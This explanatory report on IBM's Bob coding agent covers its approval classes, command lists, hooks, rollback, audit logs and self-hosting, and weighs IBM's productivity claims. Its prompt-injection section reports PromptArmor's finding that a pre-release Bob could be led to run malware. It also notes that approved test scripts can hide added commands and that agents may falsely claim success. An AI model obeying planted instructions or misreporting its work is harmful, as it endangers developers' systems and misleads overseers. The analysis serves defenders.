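Bob's model receives custom rules only as text, although IBM's April launch post says they "enforce coding standards on Bob". If the portal's rules file contains "Never edit the payments folder", the model will probably comply, but the rule won't block an edit if the model overlooks it, which is more likely when the rules file is long. Rules work well for naming conventions and preferred libraries, where an occasional lapse does little harm. To protect the payments folder, the company needs a control outside the model.

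### Approval by class of action

Before Bob runs a tool, it checks whether the developer has already approved that kind of action. If not, it shows a card with the details and waits. IBM's *Auto-approve* divides actions into nine classes. IBM rates edits and commands as high risk, MCP tools as medium to high, and reading files and activating skills as medium. It rates updating the checklist, creating subtasks, starting subagents and switching modes as low.

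V2 approves reading and searching by default, but edits, commands, MCP calls and skills still need consent. In April, IBM had similarly advised V1 users to approve read-only tools automatically and to approve write actions manually for at least the first few weeks.

V2's default saves developers many approval prompts. Suppose adding the portal's second login factor takes 40 reads, 12 edits and 8 commands. A developer who approves every action individually answers 60 prompts. With V2's default, the developer answers only the 20 for edits and commands. If six of the commands run the tests and the developer approves the test command in advance, 14 prompts remain.

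Fewer prompts may improve the checking, since someone who has just approved 40 harmless reads is likely to approve the next command without looking. But when Bob reads a file in the online service, the contents go to a model outside the company, and by default V2 doesn't ask for approval first. A complete `.bobignore` is therefore more important in V2 than it was for a V1 user who approved each read.

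Even if a developer turns on automatic approval for commands, Bob runs only those that match a list of allowed commands. It compares the beginning of each command with the list, so an entry for `git status` covers that command and its options, while an entry for `git` covers everything Git can do. A commenter on an IBM Community forum points out that approving all Git commands also permits `git push`, which sends changes to a shared server, and `git reset --hard`, which can discard work. When a command has several parts, each part must match the list. Bob blocks any command that matches a separate list of denied commands, without offering an approval card.

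The lists don't show what a command will do. For example, `npm test` runs whatever the project's test script contains, and Bob can edit that script. A developer who approves both edits and `npm test` in advance has therefore also approved any commands Bob adds to the script. An optional security check looks for dangerous patterns, such as destructive deletions, and requires confirmation when it finds one, even if the command is on the allowed list.

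On the approval card, "Approve" runs a command once, while "Approve for task" adds it to the allowed commands for the rest of the task and turns on automatic approval for commands. Approval is stricter for MCP tools, because switching on the whole group only makes the tools available, and the developer still has to approve each one.

These checks also depend on software that can have faults. In July, IBM fixed a fault in how Bob recognised that a developer had declined an action, and in August it fixed one that could reset approvals during a task. IBM didn't say whether the first fault had let any declined action go ahead.

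### Approvals when nobody is watching

An unattended Bob Shell run has nobody to answer a prompt. IBM offers an option, `--command-security`, that has a language model check each shell command and blocks any it flags. If the check can't be completed, for instance because the model is unreachable, Bob Shell also blocks the command. This is safer than letting the command run, but a temporary outage could stop a nightly build.

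`bob run` checks shell commands only if the command that starts the run includes the option for this check. Enabling command security in the settings does not turn it on. A company that tested its protection in the editor could easily miss this when it moves the same job to a scheduled script. The check can also make mistakes, since a model decides which commands look harmful.

In October, IBM added a way for a company's own program to answer approval requests. Such a program could approve documentation edits and leave all other requests to a person. Approval therefore no longer guarantees that a person reviewed the action, so an auditor would need to know which approvals came from the program.

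### What rollback restores

If Bob makes an unwanted change, the developer can return the files to an earlier state. V1 used Git-based checkpoints, which were unavailable in projects without Git and slower in projects with a very long history. V2 tracks the files directly, and IBM says developers can restore them to their state before a conversation turn or a single tool call.

According to IBM's *Rollback*, Bob saves a snapshot when a task begins and again before it changes a file. The developer can undo everything since a particular message, or only the changes to one file. Each snapshot belongs to a single task and disappears when someone deletes that task's conversation. Since August, Bob has kept task history for 30 days after the last activity by default, so the snapshots probably disappear then too.

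Rollback covers only part of a project. It leaves out changes that people make by hand or with other tools, and restoring a snapshot overwrites any unsaved work. It also skips `.env` files, database files, logs, media, build output and everything listed in `.gitignore`. IBM advises listing files that contain secrets in both `.gitignore` and `.bobignore`, but Bob keeps no snapshots of files listed in `.gitignore`. If a command damages one of them, the developer needs another backup to restore it.

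Effects outside the project's files are harder to reverse. Suppose Bob adds a phone-number column to the portal's test database, changes the login code to use it and sends a test message to a customer. Rolling back restores the old code, but it doesn't remove the column or unsend the message. It also doesn't undo a change Bob has pushed to a shared server or reopen a ticket it has closed through an MCP tool. IBM's page on rollback describes only file changes, so a developer should assume that everything else is permanent and approve each action that affects more than files individually.

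### What administrators can lock

Much of this control depended on each developer choosing sensible settings until 31 August, when IBM added group policies. These let administrators lock Bob's settings on every computer they manage. Administrators distribute the policies through their company's existing management systems for Windows and macOS, or through a file on Linux. Developers can see the locked settings but cannot change them.

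The first policies let a company turn off automatic approval for chosen types of action and stop Bob from updating itself. Turning off automatic updates lets the company test each version before its developers receive it, but also delays security fixes. In September, IBM added a policy that installs required editor extensions automatically.

Administrators can also make hooks compulsory. A hook is a program that runs at a fixed point in Bob's loop, such as the start of a session or just before a tool call. For the payments folder, the company could write a hook that checks each proposed edit before Bob makes it and blocks any edit to a path beginning with `payments/`.

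A hook catches only what its program checks, so one meant to prevent edits to a file has to examine terminal commands as well as calls to the editing tools. If a hook fails, Bob continues by default, and the company has to configure the hook to block Bob when it fails. That setting is worth testing by deliberately breaking the hook and then asking Bob to make a forbidden edit.

IBM also promotes scanning for sensitive data as one of Bob's protections, but its security guidelines don't describe how the scan works. The closest feature described in those guidelines and IBM's approval guide is the check on commands, which looks for possible credential theft, among other things. A company that already scans its repositories for passwords therefore has reason to keep doing so.

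| Control | Does software enforce it? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| `.bobignore` | Yes, in Bob's own tools | Other programs may still open the file |
| Rules and `agents.md` | No, they instruct the model | The model may overlook them |
| Approval cards | Yes | Advance approvals and careless clicks |
| Denied commands | Yes | Another command may have the same effect |
| Model check on unattended commands | Software blocks what the model flags | The model may misjudge a command |
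| Blocking hooks | Yes | Actions that the hook doesn't examine |
| Group policies | Yes | Computers that the company doesn't manage |
| Rollback | Yes, after the event | Untracked files and outside effects |

### Keeping a record

A developer can use Bob Shell's task history to retrace recent work, but a company may not discover a problem until months later, after the default retention period has ended.

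The August release let companies send Bob's audit events to a security information and event management system, which collects records from many programs so that security staff can search them and set alerts. If Bob ran an unfamiliar command on fifty computers in one night, the security team could see the pattern in one place. The only such system Bob supported at first was Splunk, and customers had to ask IBM support to arrange the connection. IBM didn't say in its announcement whether the events include the AI model's name, which a customer had requested earlier that month.

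In October, IBM gave administrators central control over Bob's exports through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending logs and measurements between programs. These exports can include the inputs and outputs of Bob's tools, which makes investigations easier but can also copy source code or passwords from the project into the logging system. Administrators can limit the exported fields, and the logs need the same protection as the code.

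An audit trail doesn't prevent anything by itself. Its value depends on somebody reading the alerts and being able to suspend Bob's access quickly.

### Prompt injection and the January 2026 report

In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text that a model will read, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from the user. The text could be in a web page, a comment in a downloaded library or a GitHub issue. Coding agents are exposed because they read a lot of text written by strangers. This text enters the same conversation as the developer's request, and a model cannot reliably distinguish information from instructions.

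The security company PromptArmor reported in January 2026 that Bob's pre-release version could be manipulated into running harmful commands if a user had given it broad standing permission, according to TechRadar's *IBM's AI 'Bob' could be manipulated to download and execute malware*. PromptArmor said it had published its findings early to warn users, and hoped IBM would add protections before the full release. The article included no response from IBM.

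IBM has not mentioned the report or confirmed a fix in its changelog. It has since added controls that reduce this kind of risk, including the command check in June and folder trust in August. These may address the weakness the researchers found, but IBM hasn't linked them to it or published a repeat of the test.

A rule telling the model to ignore suspicious instructions would offer limited protection, because the rule is only more text in the model's input and the model may not follow it. Requiring approval is more reliable, because the card for a harmful command appears whatever text led the model to request it. This protection depends on the developer reading the card and not having approved the command in advance. Restricting credentials limits the damage if the developer approves a harmful command by mistake.

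Some newer features bring more outside text into the conversation. Since October, Bob has automatically added instructions from connected MCP servers to its system prompt, and plugins can include their own MCP servers. IBM advises connecting only to trusted servers, so a company should review a plugin as it would any other outside software.

### Running Bob on a company's own infrastructure

Some organisations cannot send their code to an outside service. In its press release of 1 October, IBM (2026) presented a self-hosted version for them, available since 30 September. It can run in a company's own data centre, in a private cloud, or in a sovereign cloud, which is meant to keep data under a particular country's control. It can also run in an air-gapped environment, which has no connection to outside networks.

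The self-hosted version runs on OpenShift, a platform from IBM's subsidiary Red Hat for managing applications across a group of servers. Developers still get the editor, Bob Shell, skills and modes, and the company can add the packages for Java, IBM i and IBM Z if it has the right licences.

The customer also has to supply the AI model. Mishra and Sundaresan list two model families that Bob supports on a customer's own machines, NVIDIA's Nemotron and Poolside's Laguna. The customer can instead connect Bob to an outside service for Claude Sonnet 5.0, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.7 Flash or GPT 5.6 Sol. Opus 4.8 is older than the Opus 5.5 that Cloudflare used to test its router, so a self-hosting customer may have to wait for IBM to support newer models.

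A company that runs Bob in its own data centre may still have to send code outside it. Boero (2026) points out in *Avec Bob en local, IBM promet une IA de développement souveraine* that this depends heavily on the choice of model. The code can stay on the company's servers if Bob uses a copy of Nemotron hosted there, but if Bob uses Claude, it has to send the relevant code to an outside service.

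| | IBM's online service | Self-hosted with a local model | Self-hosted with an outside model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's servers | IBM provides them | The customer's | The customer's |
| Models | Several suppliers' | Nemotron or Laguna | Supported Claude, Gemini or GPT models |
| Who chooses the model | Bob's router | The customer | The customer |
| Can all code stay inside? | No | Yes | No |
| Can it work without outside connections? | No | Yes | No |

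Mishra and Sundaresan suggest that a bank could use a local model for its core banking software and an outside one for less sensitive work. At launch, the bank would have had to divide the work itself, because the self-hosted version of Bob couldn't route tasks among models. IBM plans to add routing later. Until then, self-hosting customers can't get the saving that IBM attributes to its router, although they can choose a cheaper model themselves.

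### The hardware a customer needs

LeMagIT's *IDE agentique* (2026) adds that a customer must be ready to manage the machines. For a local model, these include servers with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. Poolside's *Install on OpenShift*, for instance, tells customers to install the company's models on an OpenShift cluster with GPUs. A company that connects to an outside model still needs servers for Bob, but the model's supplier provides the GPUs.

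How many GPUs a company needs depends on the model and on how many developers use it at once. Take an imaginary model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, each stored in one byte. The model alone fills 100 gigabytes of memory. Each active conversation needs more. If every token takes a quarter of a megabyte, a conversation of 28,000 tokens needs 7 gigabytes, and twenty of them need 140:

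100 + 20 × 7 = 240 gigabytes

Three 80-gigabyte GPUs would be full, so the company would need at least four. Real models vary widely in both figures, and longer conversations would raise the total. The company also has to pay for this capacity at night and during holidays, whereas an online customer uses few Bobcoins when its developers are away.

Self-hosting also brings maintenance work. For example, IBM's October release fixed security flaws in two software libraries inside Bob. In an air-gapped environment, someone has to bring in and install such an update. Companies should also test a local model on their own tasks before buying hardware for it, because reports about Bob's online service are weak evidence of how well Bob works with Nemotron or Laguna.

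### Hosting in Europe and Japan

Companies that mainly need to keep their data in a particular region may not have to host Bob themselves. In July, IBM announced regional deployment in Europe and Japan to help customers meet data residency requirements, the rules on where an organisation may store or process data.

IBM's announcement didn't say where the AI models run. An online service could store a conversation in Europe and still send it to a model elsewhere. IBM's documentation treats storage, data processing and inference (running the model) as separate layers of data residency. A customer should get the location of each in writing, along with that of any backup service that takes over during an outage.

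In August, IBM fixed an error that sent some model requests to the wrong region. The affected requests were made with API keys, the credentials that programs use to log in. IBM said the error could cause login failures but didn't say whether a model in the wrong region had processed any customer data.

The storage location also doesn't determine which country's laws apply, since American authorities can in some cases require an American company to hand over data it stores in Europe. IBM says it doesn't train on customers' prompts, but a bank may still have to show its regulator who else could gain access to the data. If the regulator won't accept any outside access, the bank needs the self-hosted version with a local model.

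## How do IBM's own staff use Bob, and what do they report?

IBM's staff had Bob for about nine months before anyone else could buy it, so most of the early experience with it is theirs. In April 2026, weeks after the March release, only 200 people had signed up for the public version, according to The Stack's *Big Blue says its sleeper AI tool 'Bob' boosted dev productivity 45%* (2026). The evidence IBM has published from its staff is mainly a few interviews, a series of user counts and some average savings.

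### Prototypes, and the last 20 percent

For *AI coding tools speed the sprint from idea to working demo*, Brodsky (2026) interviewed Ash Minhas, a technical content manager and AI advocate at IBM, who uses Bob to build demonstrations and technical prototypes. Minhas used to spend a lot of time on research before writing any code. Now Bob scans the documentation and specifications, and Minhas gets to a prototype sooner. He can try out an idea before deciding whether it is worth building.

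Minhas finds the first 30 percent of a project "super easy". Getting from there to 80 percent takes more prompting. For the last 20 percent, he has to read the code and then either write a more precise prompt, which may undo some of the finished work, or write the code by hand. These percentages are his impression of how complete a program is, not how long each stage takes. In its launch post, the Bob team similarly advised developers to work in several turns instead of relying on one long prompt that gets 80 percent of a change right.

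IBM published the interview on its own site, and Minhas's job affects how far his experience applies to others. A demonstration can often leave out much of the last 20 percent. Someone presenting a booking application knows which buttons to press, so the application doesn't have to handle two people booking the same seat at once. A production system has to handle this because it will eventually happen, and its developers also have to preserve years of existing data and avoid breaking other programs that depend on the system. Minhas's account is therefore reasonable evidence that Bob speeds up the start of new work, but weak evidence about maintaining old systems, which is the work IBM emphasises when it sells Bob.

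John Duigenan, a Distinguished Engineer and technology sales leader, also uses Bob to try out ideas. He began programming at 11 but wrote less code as he moved into senior jobs, and told IBM that Bob had let him return to it. In an ongoing experiment, he is testing whether companies could cancel some of their smaller software subscriptions and rebuild the functions they need. Some firms have dozens or even hundreds of these services, each doing one narrow job. A company that did this would also have to maintain the new programs, and Duigenan says teams should plan for security and maintenance before they generate code. He now spends more time reviewing the AI's output than creating everything himself.

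### More freedom in new code, less in existing code

Gabe Goodhart, IBM's Chief Architect of AI Open Innovation, gave IBM a more detailed account of his routine. He uses both Bob Shell and a competing agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, and mostly describes them together, so his experience isn't evidence about Bob alone.

For a new project, Goodhart describes what the program should do and lists constraints such as licensing and testing practices. He works through a plan with the agent, then lets it write the whole program without asking for approval while he does something else. He saves the unedited result as a single commit, then reworks it piece by piece.

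He watches small fixes much more closely. He describes the bug, suggests where it might be, and has the agent write a short script that reproduces it. He continues only when he is sure the script triggers the real fault and "that the AI didn't just claim success". The same script can then test the repair. For large features, he spends more time preparing, collecting similar work from other projects and online discussions, and then works closely with the agent.

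Goodhart always makes the commits himself, which forces him to decide what counts as finished. He also says that prompting has made him write down thinking he used to keep in his head. The main drawback for him is distraction. He often works on three things at once while the agents write code, and finds it harder to keep the details of any one problem in mind.

*Boost Developer Productivity with IBM Bob*, a post on the personal blog of IBM's Niklas Heidloff, gives similar advice. Heidloff accepts automatic approval for demonstrations and quick prototypes but wants a person to approve each action in an existing application. One of his favourite uses is pointing Bob at an error message. Before, he had to search for the message online, find the right discussion and apply the answer by hand.

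In the same post, Heidloff describes a colleague who spent two hours generating a new application with AI and then two weeks fixing it, the least favorable story in any of these accounts. He doesn't name the tool, so it may not have been Bob, and the post dates from late 2025, when models were weaker.

IBM chose whom to interview for its own articles, and probably didn't look for employees who had given up on Bob. The interviews are still useful because Minhas and Goodhart describe specific problems that another team could watch for. However, none of the four interviewees describes changing a COBOL or RPG program that a business depends on.

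### From 100 developers to 100,000

IBM's first public user count came in October 2025, when Sundaresan, in *Announcing IBM Project Bob*, reported over 6,000 developers. Two weeks later, in remarks on its third-quarter results, IBM (2025) told investors that the number had passed 8,000. The count then rose quickly:

| Date | People IBM counted | Average gain given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 100 developers | None | IBM, launch release |
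| 7 October 2025 | Over 6,000 developers | 45% | Sundaresan |
| 22 October 2025 | Over 8,000 developers | 45% | IBM, remarks to investors |
| Late 2025 | Over 10,000 developers | 45% | Nicoud |
| January 2026 | Over 20,000 "IBMers" | 45% | IBM, remarks to investors |
| 28 April 2026 | Over 80,000 employees | 45% | IBM, launch release |
| June 2026 | Over 100,000 developers "onboarded" | None | IBM, V2 post |

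The largest jump came between January and April, when the count quadrupled. The Stack reported in April that IBM had moved its entire developer team to Bob. If so, much of the growth reflects a company decision, and the count of 80,000 people doesn't show how many prefer Bob to other tools.

The table also mixes different groups of people. In its first-quarter remarks, a few days before the April launch, IBM (2026) said that its "entire developer workforce" was using Bob. In the launch release, it counted just over 80,000 employees. By June, it was counting more than 100,000 developers. IBM is unlikely to have hired 20,000 programmers in two months, so either it had begun to count consultants and other staff as developers, or "onboarded" includes people who seldom use Bob.

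Employees who have access to Bob or have been onboarded may not use it regularly. Access means only that IBM lets them log in. Onboarding usually adds some setup and training, such as the 75-minute workshop that IBM designed for its developers, architects, consultants and technical leaders. Somebody could try Bob in the workshop exercises and never open it again. A count of regular users needs a definition, such as everyone who gave Bob a task on at least four days in the past month.

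Other companies have counted use in this way. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) charts the number of people using each of a software company's two AI coding tools every month, based on data the company provided. Bob's V2 software also collects usage data, so IBM could probably publish monthly or weekly figures. If 40 percent of the 100,000 used Bob in a given week, for example, it would have 40,000 weekly users. That would still be a very large trial, but much smaller than the headline number implies.

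### Trying V2 on staff first

IBM began giving its staff V2's features one at a time in early May 2026, about seven weeks before the June release. According to the V2 post, each feature had "real production use" before customers received it. IBM's developers work on everything from mainframes to cloud services, so they are more likely than a small group of testers to notice a fault that appears only in a very old or very large project.

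The trial missed some problems, including the approval fault that IBM fixed in August. IBM hasn't said how many people tried each feature or what it changed in response.

IBM could have used its gradual rollout to gather better evidence than a survey provides. It could have randomly chosen which teams received subagents in May and which waited until June, then compared how long their work took. The V2 post mentions no such comparison.

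### What does a 45 percent gain mean?

"Productivity gain" could mean more work in the same time or the same work in less time, and the difference between the two is larger than it sounds. Suppose a developer normally completes 10 equal changes in a 40-hour week.

If the developer produces 45 percent more per hour, 40 hours are enough for 14.5 changes. The original 10 take 40 ÷ 1.45 = 27.6 hours, which saves 12.4 hours:

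1 − 1 ÷ 1.45 = 0.31, or 31 percent less time

If each change instead takes 45 percent less time, the original 10 take only 22 hours and save 18. In a full week, the developer could complete 18.2 changes:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.45) − 1 = 0.82, or 82 percent more output

IBM hasn't said which it means, or whether the gain applies to the whole week or only to work done with Bob. If a developer uses Bob for half of a 40-hour week and that half takes 45 percent less time, the saving is 9 hours, or 22.5 percent of the week.

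An average can also hide large differences between people, for example if half of the respondents report a gain of 90 percent and the other half report none. An earlier IBM study of watsonx Code Assistant found that gains were unevenly distributed among users, according to the summary in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026).

Gains also vary by task. IBM advertises gains of 20 to 80 percent across development tasks and time savings of more than 90 percent on repetitive work on its product page, *AI coding agent for enterprises*. In *Beyond code* (Nicoud and Brodsky, 2025), Sundaresan reported savings of 90 percent on generating tests, writing routine code and updating dependencies. If those jobs take 4 hours of a developer's 40-hour week, a 90 percent saving frees 3.6 hours, or 9 percent of the week.

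### Who answered, and when?

IBM gave the same average for 6,000 users in October 2025 and for 80,000 in April 2026. For the average to stay at 45 percent, the 74,000 newcomers would also have had to average about 45 percent. That would be surprising, since the first people to adopt a tool are often the keenest and have the most suitable work. If the newcomers had averaged 30 percent, the overall figure would have fallen to 31 percent:

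(6,000 × 45 + 74,000 × 30) ÷ 80,000 = 31.1

The simplest explanation is that IBM kept using an early result. In October, Sundaresan gave the average for "modernization, security, and new-app development projects", and the April release listed nearly the same three kinds of work, which supports this explanation. IBM may instead have run new surveys that happened to give the same number, but it hasn't published a survey date, the number of respondents or the question asked.

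In the April release, IBM described the gain as self-reported by "those surveyed". In its remarks to investors a few days earlier, it had given the gain right after saying that all its developers used Bob, without mentioning a survey. A listener could easily have concluded that IBM had measured its entire workforce. IBM's prepared remarks for the next quarter, in the *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), mention Bob but give neither the 45 percent gain nor the number of users.

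IBM has also told investors about annual productivity savings of $4.5 billion, but these aren't evidence for Bob. They come from a programme that began in 2023 and covers finance, sales, human resources and other departments. In October 2025, when only about 8,000 developers had Bob, IBM already expected to reach that total.

Reports on other surveys include details that IBM could also disclose. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) describes an anonymous survey completed by about 8,000 engineers at the bank BNY Mellon, of whom 2,989 answered the two questions about AI coding assistants. The paper also notes that engineers decided for themselves whether those questions were relevant, so some AI users may have skipped them. IBM itself has published similar details in its study of watsonx Code Assistant, which reported 669 survey respondents and 15 participants in usability tests.

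### The Instana and Maximo teams

IBM's April release gives higher figures for two of its product teams. Developers of Instana, which monitors how applications are running, reported spending 70 percent less time on selected tasks and saving an average of 10 hours a week. Together, these figures show how much time the tasks took before:

10 ÷ 0.70 = 14.3 hours before, and 4.3 hours with Bob

A 70 percent cut in time means that a developer could do 3.3 times as much work per hour on those tasks. But the tasks had taken up only 14.3 hours of a 40-hour week, so the cut saves about 10 hours, or 25 percent of the week. A developer who spent those 10 hours on the same mix of work as the other 30, still with Bob's help, would get about a third more done.

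This makes the company-wide average harder to interpret. IBM presents Instana as a team with above-average results, but its saving of 10 hours a week is less than the 12.4 or 18 hours that a 45 percent gain would save over a whole week. The two claims are easier to reconcile if the 45 percent also covers only part of each person's work.

The developers of Maximo, IBM's software for managing equipment and maintenance, tested Bob on tasks that involved writing or restructuring code. IBM says tasks that normally took days took hours, and estimates that Bob reduced the time needed by 69 percent. At that rate, a 16-hour task would take about 5 hours.

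IBM doesn't say how many tasks the Maximo team tried, who chose them or how anyone arrived at the normal time. It also doesn't say whether the time with Bob includes review. If a colleague needed 3 hours to check the 5-hour change, the total would be 8 hours and the saving would fall from 69 to 50 percent.

### Why people misjudge the time they save

To report a time saving, a developer has to compare how long a task took with a guess at how long it would have taken without Bob. Developers often underestimate how long their work will take, but when they use a coding agent, they may overestimate how long the task would have taken by hand.

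*One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The trial used models from early 2025, and today's are much stronger, so the 19 percent figure is a poor estimate of Bob's effect on speed. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is still relevant, because better models don't make people better at estimating time.

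The timing of a survey also affects its results. People remember an agent writing a whole application in a few minutes. They remember the repairs less well, because that work is spread over the following days and someone else may do it. Heidloff's colleague would probably have answered a questionnaire enthusiastically after the first two hours. Two weeks later, repairs would have taken up about 80 of the project's 82 working hours.

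The people who reply may also be unusual. Imagine that IBM sends a questionnaire to 1,000 users and 300 keen ones reply, with an average gain of 45 percent. If the other 700 gained only 15 percent, the true average is 24 percent:

0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 15 = 24

A survey of current users also leaves out anyone who tried Bob and stopped. IBM's staff were judging a product their employer was preparing to sell, so some may have given generous answers, especially if the survey wasn't anonymous.

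The 45 percent figure may leave out some of Bob's value. Sundaresan said developers told IBM they could do things with Bob that they hadn't thought they could do. Duigenan's experiment is an example, since he says a project like it would once have remained a thought experiment. A question about hours saved would capture little or no benefit from it, because there is no earlier completion time to compare it with.

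## Do customer results and outside studies support IBM's claims?

Customers report large time savings with Bob on small, well-defined jobs. Almost all of their figures compare Bob with an estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken, and IBM published most of these figures. There is little outside evidence. A few experienced developers have tried Bob on old code and mostly liked it, but the controlled studies tested other tools.

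### What customers report

IBM has published case studies of three customers. *The new pace of modernization* describes how Blue Pearl, a South African consultancy, upgraded its own application. *Breaking a Java 8 deadlock to open up the way forward* covers the Dutch software company Migrato, and the third case study covers APIS IT, the Croatian public IT provider.

Other results come from press releases and a webinar. In July, IBM (2026) announced a project with Ejada, a Saudi company and IBM business partner. Two days later, IBM (2026) quoted Blue Pearl again, along with Jack Henry, which makes banking software. *Early Bob Excels In Medhost IBM i Tryout* (Woodie, 2026) covers a webinar that Medhost, which makes hospital software, gave with IBM.

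| Customer | Task | Baseline | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Pearl | Java upgrade of one application | About 30 days, from similar past work | 3 days, over 160 hours saved | IBM, case study |
| Blue Pearl | "Legacy modernization program" | Nine months with 14 engineers, projected | 3 days | IBM, July release |
| APIS IT | Moving .NET services to a newer version | "Probably" a couple of weeks | 4 to 6 hours | IBM, case study |
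| APIS IT | Documenting a 20-year-old mainframe application | Manual work, no time given | 10 times faster | IBM, case study |
| Migrato | Rewriting a Java installer in C++ | Several weeks, expected | 3 days | IBM, case study |
| Medhost | Writing RPG code | Coding without AI, estimated | Up to 50% less effort on some projects | Woodie |
| Ejada | Analysing old systems | Not given | Up to 40% less effort | IBM, July release |
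| Jack Henry | Maintaining a large RPG codebase | None | No figure | IBM, July release |
| Ernst & Young | Modernizing a tax platform | None | No figure | IBM, April release |

None of these customers did the same job both with and without Bob, which is understandable because doing so would be expensive. Every saving therefore depends on how accurate the estimate was.

### Blue Pearl: 30 days or nine months?

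Blue Pearl's application, BlueApp, matches consultants with work. IBM's case study describes BlueApp's three-day upgrade from Java 11 to Java 25. The team scanned the code and planned on the first day, changed the code and its libraries on the second, and tested and released the result on the third.

CoderLegion's *IBM Bob Turned a 30-Day Java Upgrade Into a 3-Day Sprint*, a post on a developer community site, adds that the application had more than 50 outdated libraries and no automated tests. The team spent about three hours giving Bob diagrams and documentation, and a senior developer reviewed every recommendation. The post gives the new version as Java 21, so at least one of the two accounts is wrong about the version.

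IBM calls the result "~90% faster delivery", which is right for the number of days. The saving in work looks smaller. CoderLegion gives the baseline as at least 30 person-days, or 240 hours:

240 − 160 = 80 hours of remaining work

160 ÷ 240 = 67 percent saved

Eighty hours of work over three days would keep three or four people busy. IBM reports saving "160+" hours, so the real saving may be higher, but it would have to be 216 hours to reach 90 percent. Saving two-thirds of the work would still be an excellent result.

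In July, Blue Pearl's chief executive, Saireshan Govender, described a much larger saving. He said Bob had taken three days to finish a programme "originally projected to take nine months with 14 engineers". That projection amounts to 126 engineer-months, or about 2,500 person-days, which is about 84 times the baseline for the Java upgrade.

IBM hasn't said whether these are the same project, though the customer, the tool and the three days all match. A month earlier, IBM (2026) had issued a release entirely about Blue Pearl that described the Java upgrade and didn't mention nine months. In November, IBM's product page still gave only the Java figures. If Blue Pearl had a second and far more impressive project, IBM would have had good reason to feature it there. But an 84-fold difference is hard to explain if both accounts describe one job, and a "program" may include much more than a Java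 upgrade.

The 126 engineer-months figure is a forecast, not a record of time spent. Forecasts for large projects often include meetings, approvals, user testing and extra time for problems. Unless Blue Pearl also did all of that in the three days, the forecast covered more work than Bob's three days did. The 30-day figure is the better comparison because it is at least based on experience with similar upgrades.

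The case study limits the claim of "zero post-deployment defects" to "the initial stabilization window" but does not give the length of that window, and IBM's April release omits the limit. CoderLegion reports that automated tests now cover 92 percent of an application that previously had none. Because none of these tests predate the project, they may record some old mistakes as correct behaviour.

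Blue Pearl has a commercial interest in the case study too, because it plans to sell similar upgrades to its own clients. The case study mentions 15 to 20 possible deals.

### APIS IT and Migrato

IBM's case study of APIS IT covers work largely unrelated to IBM's own platforms. Bob moved several services from an old version of .NET, Microsoft's development platform, to .NET 8. Solution architect Veran Pokornić says this took four to five hours, while IBM reports five to six. That discrepancy is small compared with the two-week baseline. The bigger problem is that the baseline is Pokornić's guess about what "would probably" have happened without Bob.

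APIS IT also had Bob document more than 36 mainframe jobs in Croatian. IBM reports "100% operator verified accuracy", meaning that people who run the jobs checked the text. They were qualified to judge it, but IBM doesn't say how many took part or whether they looked for missing steps as well as wrong ones. IBM also reports that the rewritten code for another old service had no compilation errors, but that doesn't show that the code behaves like the original.

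The Migrato case is smaller but more informative, because IBM reports the time spent writing code separately from the time spent checking it. Migrato's installer ran on Java 8, so it could not cleanly replace the Java version it depended on. One developer used Bob to plan a C++ version and generate the code in less than a day. Review, testing and integration took about two-thirds of the three-day total. Developers compared the new installer with the old one and reused existing tests, which is stronger evidence than tests written only for the new code. They also found and fixed a timing fault.

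Migrato's six developers mainly know Java and Python. Without Bob, they would presumably have spent part of the "several weeks" learning C++. They now have to maintain a program in a language that few of them know well, and the three days don't include that work.

### Medhost, Jack Henry and other customers with old business systems

Medhost gives the most useful account of RPG work. Its technology chief, Michael Bowen, said Bob had cut manual coding by "up to 50 percent" in certain projects, compared with using no AI. IBM describes this figure as an estimate from beta use. Medhost had also tried other AI assistants alongside Bob, and Bob's gain over those is probably smaller than its gain over no AI. Bowen said Bob had been more useful for RPG than any of the others.

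He also said Bob combined several complex SQL statements into one more efficient statement, although Medhost's engineers thought they had already optimised them as far as they could. He said it also found which programs used a piece of code, a job that used to take a lot of time. Medhost tried Bob on only a limited number of projects. Its developers became more effective after some days of learning to split up the work.

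Jack Henry's chief architect says Bob speeds up RPG development, improves code quality and helps developers understand decades-old systems. He gives no figures, and Ernst & Young's statement has none either. Ejada's figure is a maximum, and as an IBM business partner, Ejada benefits when customers buy IBM products.

### What independent users found

Nick Litten, an IBM i developer who also sells training, ran the closest thing to a public comparison. In Litten (2026), *IBM BOB vs VSCODE AI*, he gave Bob and the free AI in VS Code the same three tasks on an old RPG program:

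- **Clickable buttons:** Bob came close, but its code had compile errors. VS Code's AI made a similar mistake and left some old logic in place. Litten preferred Bob's version.
- **100 rows of test data:** Bob produced 95 rows and VS Code 96. Some of Bob's names had 11 characters in a field that holds 10, so its script failed. Litten gave this task to VS Code.
- **Replacing old file operations with SQL:** Bob wrote clean code that kept the program's paging. VS Code's version did not compile at first and needed more editing. Bob won.

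Litten used one program, ran each task once and knew which tool had produced which answer. He also suspected that VS Code's AI had copied Bob's first solution, so the two answers may not have been independent. The test therefore doesn't establish which tool is better, but it shows what kind of mistakes to expect, most of which a compiler or database would catch. Litten published the test two weeks before IBM released the package that lets Bob compile on IBM i and read the errors, so Bob might now correct some of these mistakes itself.

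In April, *IBM BOB* (Litten, 2026) had also shown Bob converting a program from the 1990s. Litten was enthusiastic and said Bob's suggestions would have taken him half a day, but he didn't time the work.

Uwe Graf, a consultant, ran the February test on mainframe code. IBM has named him an "IBM Champion", its title for outside experts who promote its technology. Graf took no measurements, but in Planet Mainframe he praised Bob's work on PL/I and assembler and found its explanations of JCL especially helpful for beginners. When restructuring COBOL, however, Bob sometimes used `GO TO`, a statement that jumps to another part of the program and is avoided in modern COBOL style.

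For Java, there seems to be no comparable outside test, although Java upgrades provide IBM's best-known customer result.

User ratings add little so far. In early August, Bob averaged 4.1 out of 5 from eight ratings on Gartner's user review page, *IBM Bob*. GitHub Copilot averaged 4.4 from 292. A single additional rating of one star would have lowered Bob's average to 3.8. One reviewer, writing in Japanese, complained that creating new programs was still difficult, whereas IBM's own staff found that part of the work easiest.

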